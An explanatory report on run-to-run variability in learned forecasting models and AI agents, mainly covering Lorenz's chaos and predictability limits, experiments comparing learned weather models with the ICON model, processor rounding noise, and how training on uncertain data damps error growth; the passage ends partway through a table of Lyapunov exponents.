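# Run-to-run variability and sensitivity to small perturbations in learned forecasting models and AI agents

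## What can differ between two runs, and how small errors grow

Run-to-run variability is the difference between a system's outputs when it is given the same task more than once. A weather model that uses random numbers may forecast from the same morning's data that a storm will reach Hamburg in one run and Copenhagen in the next. A software assistant may fix a bug on Monday and fail to fix the same bug on Tuesday. The size of these differences affects how much a single output should be trusted. In some systems, it is also relevant to how far ahead anyone could predict, even with much better data.

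A weather forecast starts from an analysis, the forecasters' best estimate of the present atmosphere from observations and a model. A physics-based model steps this estimate forward by numerically solving the equations of atmospheric motion. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past data, usually about forty years of reanalysis (analyses of past weather), to predict the next state from the current one. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write this as x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)), where x is the three-dimensional state of the global atmosphere, NN is the network and Δt is often between 6 and 24 hours.

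Forecasting centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts of the same period from slightly different starting conditions. An ensemble typically has 50 members, according to Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. The variance among the members, called the spread, is small when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and large when it is not.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. At each step, the model writes a message or a command for a tool such as a web browser. The program carries out any command and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The agent trajectory is the whole sequence of messages, commands and results.

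### Five sources of difference

The most obvious reason two runs differ is that their inputs differ. Weather researchers often make a tiny change to the input on purpose, called a perturbation. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, took five samples of the uncertainty in a European analysis, shrank each to a thousandth of its size and started one forecast from each. For a language model, the perturbation can be a reworded question.

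A training seed is a number that determines a neural network's random initial weights and the random order in which it receives its training examples. If an engineer trains the same network twice on the same electricity-demand data, once with seed 1 and once with seed 2, the two trained models will have different weights. They will usually give slightly different forecasts of tomorrow's demand, although each model may produce exactly the same forecast every time it runs on the same input.

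The sampling seed sets the random choices made when a trained model runs. GenCast, a learned weather model that can produce many possible forecasts from the same starting conditions, uses a seed to fix the random noise field behind each forecast. A language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so changing the seed can change the word it produces.

Numerical noise comes from rounding. Learned weather models and language models both run on computer arithmetic that keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Different processors may order or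 round the same sum differently, and Selz and Craig noticed that some learned weather models gave significantly different forecasts on a CPU and on a GPU.

An agent's environment can also change between runs, even if the model, prompt and seeds stay the same. For example, an agent that looks up a train fare on Monday and again on Tuesday may find that the railway has raised the price or that the site is down. A weather model has no real counterpart to this, because it takes in no outside data after the initial condition.

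In practice, several of these sources act together, so an experimenter has to hold the other four constant to measure one. This is fairly easy for a weather model on a fixed machine but much harder for an agent on the live web.

### The rollout

A learned weather model with a six-hour step needs forty steps to reach day ten. Each output becomes the next input, and a long prediction made this way is called a rollout. In the second step, the network processes any error in the first output as if it were real weather, transforming that error and adding a new one.

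Whether a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks over time depends on the transformation applied at each step. If two inputs differ by a small amount e, the outputs differ by about a·e, where a is the local slope of the transformation. After n steps, the difference is about e multiplied by the slopes at each step, a₁a₂…aₙ. The difference grows if the geometric mean of these slopes is above one and dies out if it is below one. Feeding outputs back as inputs therefore lets instability compound, but does not by itself make a system unstable.

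*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) gives a rule that can be worked out by hand. It starts with a number M between 0 and 1. If M is below one half, the next number is 2M; if it is above, the next number is 2 − 2M. The slope is 2 or −2 everywhere, so a small gap between two sequences doubles at every step. Starting from 0.400, the sequence alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. Starting from 0.401, it goes 0.802, 0.396, 0.792, 0.416, 0.832, 0.336, 0.672, 0.656. After eight steps, the initial gap of 0.001 has grown to 0.256, exactly 2⁸ times as large. At the ninth step it shrinks to 0.112, because both numbers must stay between 0 and 1, which leaves little room for the gap to double again. Forecasters call it saturation when two runs are no more alike than two states picked at random.

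Lorenz arrived at this rule by idealising a graph of successive peaks in a simulated flow. He remarked that an investigator who knew nothing of the underlying equations could forecast from the graph alone by applying it repeatedly. This is a simple version of the rollouts that learned models produce sixty years later, and he named both of its weak points, the exactness of the graph and the accuracy of the starting values.

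An agent's run has the same loop. If the agent guesses a wrong file name at step three, that guess is part of the input to every later step. But the agent can read an error message and correct itself, which amounts to a factor below one. There is also no obvious measure of distance between two texts to use as e. Whether differences between agent runs grow, and by what law, has to be measured, and the formulas below cannot be assumed to apply.

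### Exponential growth and the prediction time

If the difference between two trajectories grows in proportion to its own size, it follows

d(t) = d₀ exp(λt),

where d₀ is the initial difference and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate. Strictly, λ is the limit of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀) when first d₀ goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. The order of the limits matters: the difference has to stay tiny throughout, or saturation would spoil the average. For the doubling rule above, λ is ln 2 per step. In common usage a system is chaotic if it has at least one positive exponent.

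The prediction time follows in two lines. Let D be the largest error that the user of a forecast will tolerate. The forecast fails at the time T when d(T) = D, so D/d₀ = exp(λT), and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(D/d₀).

If errors double every day, λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per day. When the initial error is a tenth of the tolerated error, T = ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 3.3 days. If better instruments cut the initial error to a hundredth of the tolerated error, T rises to 6.6 days. Each further tenfold cut adds only another 3.3 days. A 100-day forecast would need an initial error 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, times smaller than the tolerated error.

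Errors grow somewhat more slowly than this in the atmosphere. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that errors in the global models of the day doubled every two to four days. With a doubling time of three days, cutting the initial error tenfold would extend the useful forecast by about ten days. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* more recently estimated that the same cut would add up to five days to the roughly ten that forecasters manage now. That would fit a doubling time of a day and a half, but it would also fit a growth rate that changes over time, and there are good reasons to think the rate does change.

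### Chaos without a limit

The system that made chaos famous has three variables. Lorenz took a model of a fluid layer heated from below and cut it down to

dX/dt = σ(Y − X), dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y, dZ/dt = XY − bZ,

with σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3. X stands for the strength of the convection, Y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z for the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. He started the system close to rest and stepped it forward on a computer that needed about a second per step. For some 1,650 steps it swung back and forth around one steady state with slowly growing amplitude. After that Y changed sign at irregular intervals.

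He also gave a general argument for why such behaviour has to be unstable. If a system's states stay within bounds and its initial transients have died away, its trajectory eventually comes back very close to a state it has visited before. A stable trajectory would then stay close to its earlier course and very nearly repeat itself forever. A trajectory that never settles into repetition therefore cannot be stable, and two states that differ imperceptibly may end up far apart.

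Yet the same paper relies on a property that sets no limit on how far ahead the system can be predicted. Over any fixed period, the forecast's end point approaches the true end point as its starting point approaches the true starting point. A forecast can therefore reach any horizon if the initial error is small enough, though the tolerable error shrinks exponentially as the horizon lengthens. Predictability also depends on where the system starts. Palmer illustrates this with a small ring of starting points, which keeps its size in one region of the system but in another spreads until the forecast is worthless.

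### Lorenz's argument for many scales

The three equations do not describe how large and small motions affect each other. The atmosphere has cyclones a thousand kilometres across, clouds inside them and eddies inside the clouds, and errors in the smaller motions grow faster. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some deterministic fluids of this kind are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In such a fluid, two nearly identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, and reducing the initial error would not lengthen that time.

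The argument needs one fact about turbulence. In the range of scales through which energy passes from large eddies to small ones, the typical speed of an eddy of size L is proportional to L^(1/3). The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, hence proportional to L^(2/3). Now assume that an error which has ruined the forecast at scale L/2 needs about one turnover time to ruin it at scale L. To travel from some very small scale up to L, the error has to pass through L/4, L/2 and all the other halvings, and each stage takes 2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.63 times as long as the stage above it. If the largest stage takes a time τ, the total is

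τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ.

The sum stays finite however many small scales it includes. Its three largest terms make up three quarters of it, and the six largest fifteen sixteenths. If τ is an illustrative four days, observing every eddy down to a sixty-fourth of L would give a forecast of about ten days, and observing all the smaller ones too would add well under a day. Palmer uses a ratio of one half, for which the series sums to 2, so refining a seven-day model endlessly would extend its forecasts to no more than fourteen days.

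The series converges only if small eddies evolve faster than large ones. If every stage took equally long, the series would be 1 + 1 + 1 + … and better observations would always extend the forecast range. Lorenz's result therefore requires that the energy of the flow not fall off too steeply towards small scales. With his constants, he found that forecasts could extend about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest scales.

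The same scaling shows how the prediction time depends on the size of the initial error. An eddy with half the speed turns over in a quarter of the time. If an error of size d grows at the pace of eddies whose speed is d, its growth rate is proportional to 1/d², so d² increases linearly with time, whereas in the simple formula the error grows exponentially. The prediction time, in which the error grows from d₀ to D, is then proportional to D² − d₀². It therefore has an upper limit proportional to D², however small d₀ is. The table compares the two laws.

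| Initial error as a share of the tolerated error | One growth rate, errors doubling daily | Many scales, as a share of the finite limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 days | 99% |
| 1/100 | 6.6 days | 99.99% |
| 1/1000 | 10.0 days | 99.9999% |

This also explains why the Lyapunov exponent is a poor guide to how long a weather forecast stays useful. In turbulence, the smallest and fastest eddies set the exponent. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) takes a wind of 10 metres per second and a length of a kilometre as ordinary atmospheric values. By its scaling relations, the smallest eddies then move at about 6 centimetres per second and turn over in about three thousandths of a second. The formula for T holds only for errors smaller than the speed of these eddies, so it is useless to a forecaster. Errors of a metre per second grow much more slowly, at a rate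 set by larger eddies, so a forecast can be good for days even when the exponent is huge.

In 1975, Lorenz described how small errors grow in weather forecasts. Errors in the smallest scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have produced errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed in the larger scales. These larger-scale errors then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasting has an absolute limit of a few weeks. Later experiments with detailed physics-based models gave a limit of about two weeks.

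The main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with the energy spectrum of three-dimensional turbulence. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) also complicates the textbook history by crediting the meteorologist Douglas Lilly with building a convergent series from turnover times. Nobody has proved that the exact equations of fluid motion have a finite predictability limit. Palmer links this question to the unsolved Millennium Prize problem on whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions. For now, the limit is supported by a scaling argument and simulations, which are decent evidence.

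### Two meanings of "butterfly effect"

In everyday use, "the butterfly effect" means sensitivity to initial conditions, which the 1963 system has. Lorenz introduced the butterfly in a 1972 talk about systems with many interacting scales, and Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that he meant the finite limit on predicting such systems. This report uses that narrower sense, in which smaller errors grow faster, so the system can be predicted only a finite time ahead, however small the initial error. A system can be chaotic without having this limit.

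Researchers disagree about whether a real butterfly could affect the weather. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in *Butterfly effects* that it cannot cause a tornado, because molecular friction destroys such a small motion. Valadão and colleagues point out that a tiny disturbance may shrink at first and then grow exponentially, though their turbulence model is simplified and has no spatial structure. Their disagreement does not affect the argument about forecast errors, which are far larger than the disturbance from a wingbeat.

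Present-day forecasts mostly suffer from plain sensitivity, because their initial errors are already large at the scales of whole weather systems. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that the butterfly effect dominates only when the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its current size.

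## How learned weather models respond to tiny changes in the starting state

Errors in today's estimates of the starting state are too large to show the butterfly effect, so researchers look for it by running a model several times from almost identical states and measuring how fast the runs separate. In a physics-based model, the differences grow very rapidly in the first hours and more slowly as they get larger. Selz and Craig tested six learned models and found that the rapid early growth was either missing or an artifact of computer arithmetic.

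### A pilot study with Pangu-Weather

An initial 2023 study compared one learned model, Pangu-Weather, with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Pangu-Weather is a neural network whose forecasts were slightly better than those of the leading model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each model made five forecasts from starting states that differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the day's analysis. Each then made five more from states whose differences were a thousand times smaller.

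The two models broadly agreed when the differences between starting states were full-size. When the differences were tiny, ICON's forecasts separated extremely fast in the first three hours, while the variance among Pangu's was only about three times its starting value after three days. By then, Pangu's variance was about a hundred thousand times smaller than ICON's. Pangu's errors also grew in nearly the same places whether they started large or tiny, unlike ICON's. If the atmosphere behaved as it does in Pangu, better measurements of the starting state could extend weather forecasts indefinitely.

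The two researchers thought it very unlikely that other learned models of the time would behave much differently, because those models had learned from similar data. But they did not account for the type of processor, which makes no difference for Pangu but matters a great deal for some other models. The pilot ran entirely on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer, whereas learned models usually run on GPUs, graphics processors that do thousands of calculations at once.

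### Difference kinetic energy

Both studies measure how far the runs have separated by the difference kinetic energy,

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u is the west–east wind, v is the south–north wind and var is the variance across the ensemble members at one place and time. Selz and Craig calculate it at the level where the air pressure is 300 hectopascals, roughly nine kilometres up, and usually average it over the globe.

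If five forecasts give west–east winds of 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 metres per second at a point over the Atlantic, and south–north winds of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the sample variances are var(u) = 10/4 = 2.5 and var(v) = 2/4 = 0.5, so DKE is their sum, 3 m²/s². Because variance is calculated from squared departures from the mean, shrinking every departure to a thousandth of its size shrinks DKE to a millionth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition, so they would report 1.5 m²/s² for the same five forecasts.

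DKE measures how much forecasts differ from each other, not from the actual weather, so a model can have a very small DKE even when all five of its forecasts are wrong. Researchers also split DKE by wavelength to see whether the runs differ in single storms or in whole weather systems.

### The 2026 experiments

All the main runs start at midnight UTC on 26 June 2021, when thunderstorms were very active over North America. To estimate the error in its own analysis, ECMWF repeats the analysis many times with slightly altered observations and a slightly altered model. Selz and Craig took five of the resulting states, shrank the differences between them to 0.1% of their original size, and ran every model from them for three days. The table lists the learned models.

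| Model | How it works | Time step | Learned parameters | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer, a network that weighs the parts of its input against each other | 6 h or 24 h | 260 million | GPU (same result on CPU) |
| Aurora | Much larger transformer, trained first on many kinds of Earth data | 6 h | 1.3 billion | GPU |
| FourCastNet 2 | Treats the weather as a sum of waves on a sphere | 6 h | – | GPU and CPU |
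| GraphCast | Passes information between neighbouring points of a mesh | 6 h | 37 million | GPU and CPU |
| NeuralGCM | Solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a network for clouds, rain and radiation | 1 h | 31 million | GPU and CPU |
| GenCast | Starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a weather map remains | 12 h | – | GPU |

Aurora, GraphCast and GenCast take two successive states of the atmosphere as input. Selz and Craig perturbed only the later one, so half of the input was identical in all five runs. GenCast also requires a sampling seed, and they used the same one for every run because different seeds would have produced differences far larger than the ones they wanted to study.

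ICON ran at grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 kilometres. At 2.5 kilometres it computes the rising and sinking air in thunderstorms directly, while the coarser versions estimate the storms' effect with a simplified scheme. The 2.5-kilometre ensemble is the main standard of comparison. It took 1.3 million processor-core hours, against 16 for a Pangu ensemble in the pilot. ECMWF's analysis contains no motions as small as a single storm, so the researchers ran the 2.5-kilometre version for a day to let such motions develop before adding the perturbations.

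The 80-kilometre version of ICON is a control for smoothness. Learned models blur details that their grids are fine enough to represent, and ICON at 80 kilometres produces forecasts about as smooth as most of theirs. It still showed the fast early growth, so smoothness alone cannot explain why a learned model lacks it.

### How a tiny error spreads

Selz and Craig use a three-stage description of error growth that other meteorologists proposed in 2007. In the first stage, a tiny error grows in thunderstorms and wherever else water vapour condenses and releases heat. If a patch of air is very slightly moister in one run than in another, it may produce a cloud only in the moister run. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in the two runs no longer match at all.

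The misplaced storms then disturb the air around them as air flows outwards at the cloud tops. The disturbance is carried further by gravity waves, which are ripples that form when buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its level. The wind gradually settles into a new balance with the pressure field and the Earth's rotation, but an error remains in the balanced flow around highs and lows, and it grows as weather systems develop. After about two weeks, even patterns the size of a continent or an ocean no longer agree.

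The picture yields six predictions about what a model should do with a tiny perturbation, and the 2026 study attaches a number to each:

1. DKE should grow very fast in the first 12 hours.
2. It should be largest where rain falls. The measure is the average rainfall in the quarter of the map with the most DKE, divided by the average in the quarter with the least.
3. Its map should look unlike the map of spread in ECMWF's operational ensemble, which starts from large errors.
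4. After 12 hours it should peak at the smallest scales the model can represent.
5. It should grow mainly through the divergent wind, the part of the wind that spreads air out or draws it together, and less through the rotational wind that circles around highs and lows.
6. Ever smaller perturbations should bring ever smaller gains in how far ahead the model can predict.

The fifth number is the roughest estimate because Selz and Craig assumed the same vertical temperature structure everywhere. A full calculation would require details of that structure that learned models reproduce poorly.

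### Slow growth and false growth

In the finest ICON ensemble, DKE grew by a factor of about 100,000 in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. Wind differences, which scale with the square root of DKE, became about 300 times larger. In the coarser versions of ICON, DKE grew in the same manner but somewhat more slowly. After about 48 hours, growth in all versions had slowed to the pace of ordinary weather systems, in which errors double about once a day.

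The learned models fell into two groups, and two of the models landed in both, depending on the processor.

| Prediction | ICON | Pangu, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in 12 hours | Yes | No | Yes, from weak to strong |
| Largest where rain falls | Yes | No | No |
| Correlation with operational spread | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Highly variable |
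| Peak moves to small scales | Yes | No, to larger ones | Partly |
| Share of growth from divergent wind | Above 50% | 30–40% | Variable, below 50% |
| Limit to prediction | Yes | No | Yes, in some cases only faintly |

Pangu and Aurora had no fast phase. Their spread grew slowly from the start or shrank a little at first, because the models smooth away some detail in their first steps. The maps of their spread closely resembled the operational ensemble's. In these models, a tiny error behaved like an ordinary one scaled down a thousandfold. Aurora has five times as many parameters as Pangu and was trained on much broader data, including forecasts and climate simulations, but it responded to tiny errors in the same way.

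GraphCast came closest to ICON in its early growth, but its spread covered the globe fairly evenly, with no connection to rain. The spread at small scales also stopped growing too early. It should stop only at saturation, when the small-scale winds in the different runs are unrelated. The winds then average out to about zero across the runs, so var(u) + var(v) is about the average of u² + v². That is twice the kinetic energy of a kilogram of air, which is ½(u² + v²). In GraphCast and the other models with fast growth, DKE at small scales stalled at a tenth of that level or less. Most of the small-scale weather was still the same across their runs, and the differences came from something other than weather.

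### Noise from the processor

Selz and Craig reran three of the models on a CPU. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM no longer showed any fast growth. GraphCast's spread fell to about a fifth of its GPU value, so the GPU cannot be the only source of noise in that model. Aurora and GenCast would not run on a CPU, so GenCast's weak early growth could not be checked this way. Noise is probably the cause there too, because GenCast's spread is evenly scattered.

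They offer two probable reasons. One is that the same GPU program may give slightly different results each time it runs, even on identical input. *Verde* (2025), a paper on checking machine-learning computations run by someone else, explains why the order of additions matters most for highly parallel chips. A GPU divides a calculation among many threads, and chips with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory divide it differently.

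The other reason is that the models keep fewer digits when they run on a GPU. This rounding can look much like the butterfly effect. Suppose a processor rounds wind speeds to the nearest 0.05 metres per second and two runs differ by 0.002 everywhere. In most places both values round to the same number and the difference disappears. But in 4% of places the two values lie on either side of a rounding boundary, like 20.024 and 20.026, which become 20.00 and 20.05. The average squared difference then rises from 0.000004 to 0.04 × 0.0025 = 0.0001, which is 25 times as much. If the runs had differed by only 0.0002, it would have risen by a factor of 250. Smaller starting differences therefore seem to grow faster, even though the growth in this example comes entirely from rounding and not from the simulated weather.

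As a control, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran Pangu on a GPU at full single precision with no perturbation. DKE stayed at exactly zero, so neither the model nor the chip added any noise from run to run. When they switched the GPU to a lower-precision mode, small perturbations grew noticeably faster. Anyone who repeats these experiments therefore needs to report the precision settings as well as the type of processor. A run with zero perturbation is an easy way to detect a processor that gives different results each time, but it would not reveal rounding of the kind in the example, because identical runs round the same way.

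### How far ahead each model could predict

Three-day runs are long enough to show growth rates but too short to show whether a model has a predictability limit, so Selz and Craig ran five-member ensembles for 45 days. The perturbations came in ten sizes, from 100% down to 0.1% of the operational uncertainty. They ran ICON at 20, 40 and 80 kilometres because 45 days at 2.5 kilometres would have needed far too much computing time.

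They define the predictability time as the time until DKE reaches 25% of its saturation level, which corresponds to half of the saturated wind difference. They estimate the saturation level from ICON at 20 kilometres, averaging DKE between days 30 and 45 of the runs with full-size perturbations. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. A user who tolerates larger errors would get a longer predictability time from the same runs.

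If errors always grew at the same rate, a graph of predictability time against the logarithm of the starting error would be a straight line. A model with a limit produces a curve that flattens out. The study expresses the difference as

index = 1 − m₁/m₀,

where m₀ is the slope of the graph over its four largest starting errors, from 100% to 10%, and m₁ is the slope over its four smallest, from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose a tenfold cut adds four days at today's level of error but only 0.4 days once the error is down to 1%. The index is then 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. A perfectly flat end to the curve gives 1, and a straight line gives 0.

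ICON's line stayed straight until starting errors fell to about 10% of today's uncertainty. Below that, smaller errors grew faster at first, so each further reduction added less forecast time, which put the limit at about 12 to 13 days. For Pangu, Aurora and the CPU versions of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the line stayed straight down to 0.1%, with an index close to zero. This shows only that these models have no limit within a thousandfold range of starting errors. With still smaller errors, the computer's rounding would eventually interfere.

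Three of the noisy runs gave a limit, which was about 15 days for GraphCast on a GPU and about 17 days for both GraphCast on a CPU and NeuralGCM on a GPU. FourCastNet and GenCast began to level off only when the perturbations were down to 0.2% and 0.5%, respectively, so close to the end of the range that the leveling off may not be meaningful.

The same noise explains these limits. Once the perturbation is smaller than the noise, the noise becomes the real starting error, and shrinking the perturbation further has no effect. GraphCast's figures fit this fairly well. A fifth of the DKE means wind differences about 2.2 times smaller, and errors that double once a day take a little over a day to grow by that factor. This accounts for more than half of the two-day difference between its limits on the two processors. NeuralGCM is the clearest case, because with the same learned parameters it had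 a limit of 17 days on one chip and none on another, so the 17-day limit cannot be a property of the atmosphere.

### How much weight the results can bear

A single start date, especially one picked for its thunderstorms, is weak support for general claims, though the global average for late June does include summer in one hemisphere, winter in the other and many separate weather systems. Earlier work also supports ICON's part of the result. In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) had already found the same acceleration of error growth when starting errors are small. They used 12 start dates between October 2016 and September 2017, a 40-kilometre grid and 31-day runs, and estimated that perfect starting data would add four to five days to today's forecasts.

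Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested Pangu and a similar network of their own, starting forecasts from one date in every month of 2020 and 2021, with 16 ensemble members per date. When the models took 24-hour steps, small perturbations grew slowly and at a rate that did not depend on their size, as in the Selz and Craig experiments. Pangu's behaviour is therefore very unlikely to have been peculiar to one June night. The results for the other five models do not have this additional support.

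Five members give only a rough estimate of variance. If the winds at a single point followed a bell curve, the standard error would be about 70% of the variance. Averaging over the globe reduces this error a lot, and sampling error could not produce or hide a hundred-thousandfold increase. But another date or another five members might well shift the gaps of two or three days between the various limits.

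The most serious objection is that the standard is itself a model. Nobody can observe the butterfly effect directly, because that would require a second Earth identical to ours except for one tiny disturbance. Selz and Craig consider the finest ICON run the most accurate representation available, but the long runs had to use coarser versions, which represent storms with a simplified scheme that has no random variation. Selz and colleagues found that a scheme of this type lengthened the predictability time by 5 to 10% when starting errors were small. The figure of 12 to 13 days may therefore be about a day too high.

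*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* also found a limit, as with ICON, using ECMWF's own model at 9-kilometre resolution and an American model at 3 kilometres. But all of these models solve much the same equations by numerical methods, so they could share a mistake. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with such a model does not by itself make a learned model wrong. Some researchers use learned models to argue that weather is predictable for thirty days or more.

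One of Selz and Craig's experiments partly gets around the problem. They trained networks on the output of PlaSim, a simplified global climate model, so they knew the exact equations behind the data. PlaSim's smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The networks did not reproduce this growth, so they clearly misrepresented the system they were trained on. For the real atmosphere, the evidence against learned models is indirect. Selz and Craig trust physics-based models more on this question because the learned ones contradict each other and fail physical checks such as the link with rain. Their view seems more likely to be right for now.

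*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) also examined four newer models that generate ensembles with their own random noise, starting from the same June date. These models also had trouble with the rapid early growth at small scales. However, their noise is much larger than a butterfly-sized perturbation, so this was a different test, and they may respond differently to tiny changes.

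### Why operational forecasts are little affected

Learned models still make good forecasts despite how they respond to tiny changes in the starting state. An operational forecast starts from errors a thousand times larger than those in the main experiments, and errors that large grow on the scale of weather systems from the first hour. The learned models reproduce this growth well. From about 48 hours onwards, the spread of every model in the 2026 study, learned or not, grew at a similar rate. The rounding noise that dominated some of the experiments is also far too small to matter compared with real analysis errors.

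The missing growth matters for research. If an agency used Pangu to estimate the benefit of better satellites and weather balloons, every tenfold improvement would appear to add the same number of forecast days, without limit, whereas in ICON the total gain is four or five days. Selz and Craig are more worried about learned models as tools for studying the atmosphere than as forecasting systems, because later studies may rely on them for results that nobody can check against observations or a physics-based model.

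There may also be exceptions in daily forecasting. On occasional days that don't show up in the averages, forecasts for a whole region suddenly become much worse, often after heavy thunderstorms over North America or after a tropical cyclone turns into an ordinary midlatitude storm. Selz and Craig suggest that errors that start in clouds may matter much more on such days, even with today's starting data, but their experiments did not test this.

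## Why learned weather models miss the fastest error growth

The six learned models in the June 2021 experiments differ in size, design and time step, but all learned from analyses or reanalyses. The training data are therefore the obvious likely explanation for the missing error growth, and two research groups blame the data for different reasons. Selz and Craig think the data contain errors far larger than a butterfly-sized perturbation, and that training teaches a network to average over them. In a preprint from August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame coarse-graining, which removes small scales, fast changes or some variables from the data.

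### Errors in the training data

An analysis is an estimate, so neither the input nor the target in a training example is the true atmosphere. If ECMWF's figures for its own uncertainty are right, the error in an analysis is about a thousand times as large as the perturbations in the experiments. Many possible true states are compatible with the same analysis, and six hours later they may have produced quite different thunderstorms.

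How a network handles this ambiguity depends on its loss function, the score that training minimises. Suppose the score is the squared error, and the same input leads half the time to a west wind of 10 metres per second and half the time to an east wind of the same strength. Counting west winds as positive, a forecast of c has an expected squared error of ½(10 − c)² + ½(−10 − c)² = 100 + c². The best forecast is therefore c = 0, or no wind, which never occurs. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus (mean − c)², so the best forecast is the mean. Pangu-Weather minimises the absolute error instead, as *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) notes, and this favours the median. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues conclude in *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models* that a perfectly trained network predicts the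 average of all possible outcomes, in which unpredictable motions cancel out.

Averaging also removes sensitivity to the input. Eight steps of Lorenz's doubling rule turn a gap of 0.001 into one of 0.256. Suppose a network has to predict the result of those eight steps from a starting value known only to within 0.05. Over that range, the true result goes from 0 to 1 and back about thirteen times, so its average always lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Shifting the range by 0.001 replaces only 1% of it, so the average changes by at most 0.01. A network that learned this average perfectly would hardly react to a small perturbation, even though all its training examples came from a chaotic rule.

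On this view, the slow error growth in Pangu and Aurora follows from their training data and loss functions, and a bigger network would not change it. The same explanation applies to NeuralGCM, despite its physics-based core, because training adjusts its cloud and rain network towards the same target. It explains GenCast less easily, since GenCast draws one possible outcome instead of averaging. But two nearly identical inputs should give GenCast nearly the same distribution and, with a fixed sampling seed, nearly the same draw from it, so errors in the training data could hide the fast growth there too.

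Other studies have confirmed that the loss function affects how smooth a forecast is. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) found that some loss functions damp a model's variations much as averaging an ensemble does. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), changing only the loss function improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. But the 80-kilometre ICON runs showed that smoothness is a separate problem from the missing growth.

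### Twelve networks and a toy atmosphere

To test the effect of the data alone, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a system whose equations and states they knew exactly. The two-scale Lorenz 96 system has a ring of eight slow variables, X, which stand for large-scale circulation. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables, Y, which stand for small-scale processes. With their settings the equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

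dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ.

The products pass energy between neighbours, and the constant 20 keeps the system moving. The terms −X and −10Y act as friction, which is ten times stronger on the fast variables. One unit of time in this system conventionally represents about five days of weather, so each solver step represents about 36 minutes.

The researchers ran the equations for ten million steps and trained twelve networks on nine million of them. Every network had seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and was trained to minimise the squared error. Six networks predicted future states and the other six predicted past ones. In each group of six, three networks used all 264 variables and three used only the slow ones. Each set of three had one network with a time step of 36 minutes, one with 3 hours and one with 6 hours.

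The network that received only the slow variables, every six hours, is the closest counterpart to a real learned weather model. Like such a model, it forecast well, and its errors grew at the same rate whatever their size. In the network that received all the variables every 36 minutes, smaller perturbations grew faster, as they do in the true equations, and at the very start they grew even faster than in the equations. But after 4.5 days, this network's forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

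The Lyapunov exponents show the same contrast. To estimate them, the researchers started two runs 0.0001 apart, shrank the difference back to that size after every step, and averaged the growth over the equivalent of one day. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 starting points, and the doubling times calculated from those means.

| System | Errors measured in | Exponent per time unit | Doubling time |
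|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | Slow variables | 21.9 ± 6.3 | 3.8 hours |
| True equations | Fast variables | 24.3 ± 4.0 | 3.4 hours |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute step | Slow variables | 26.8 ± 6.5 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute step | Fast variables | 26.8 ± 5.9 | 3.1 hours |
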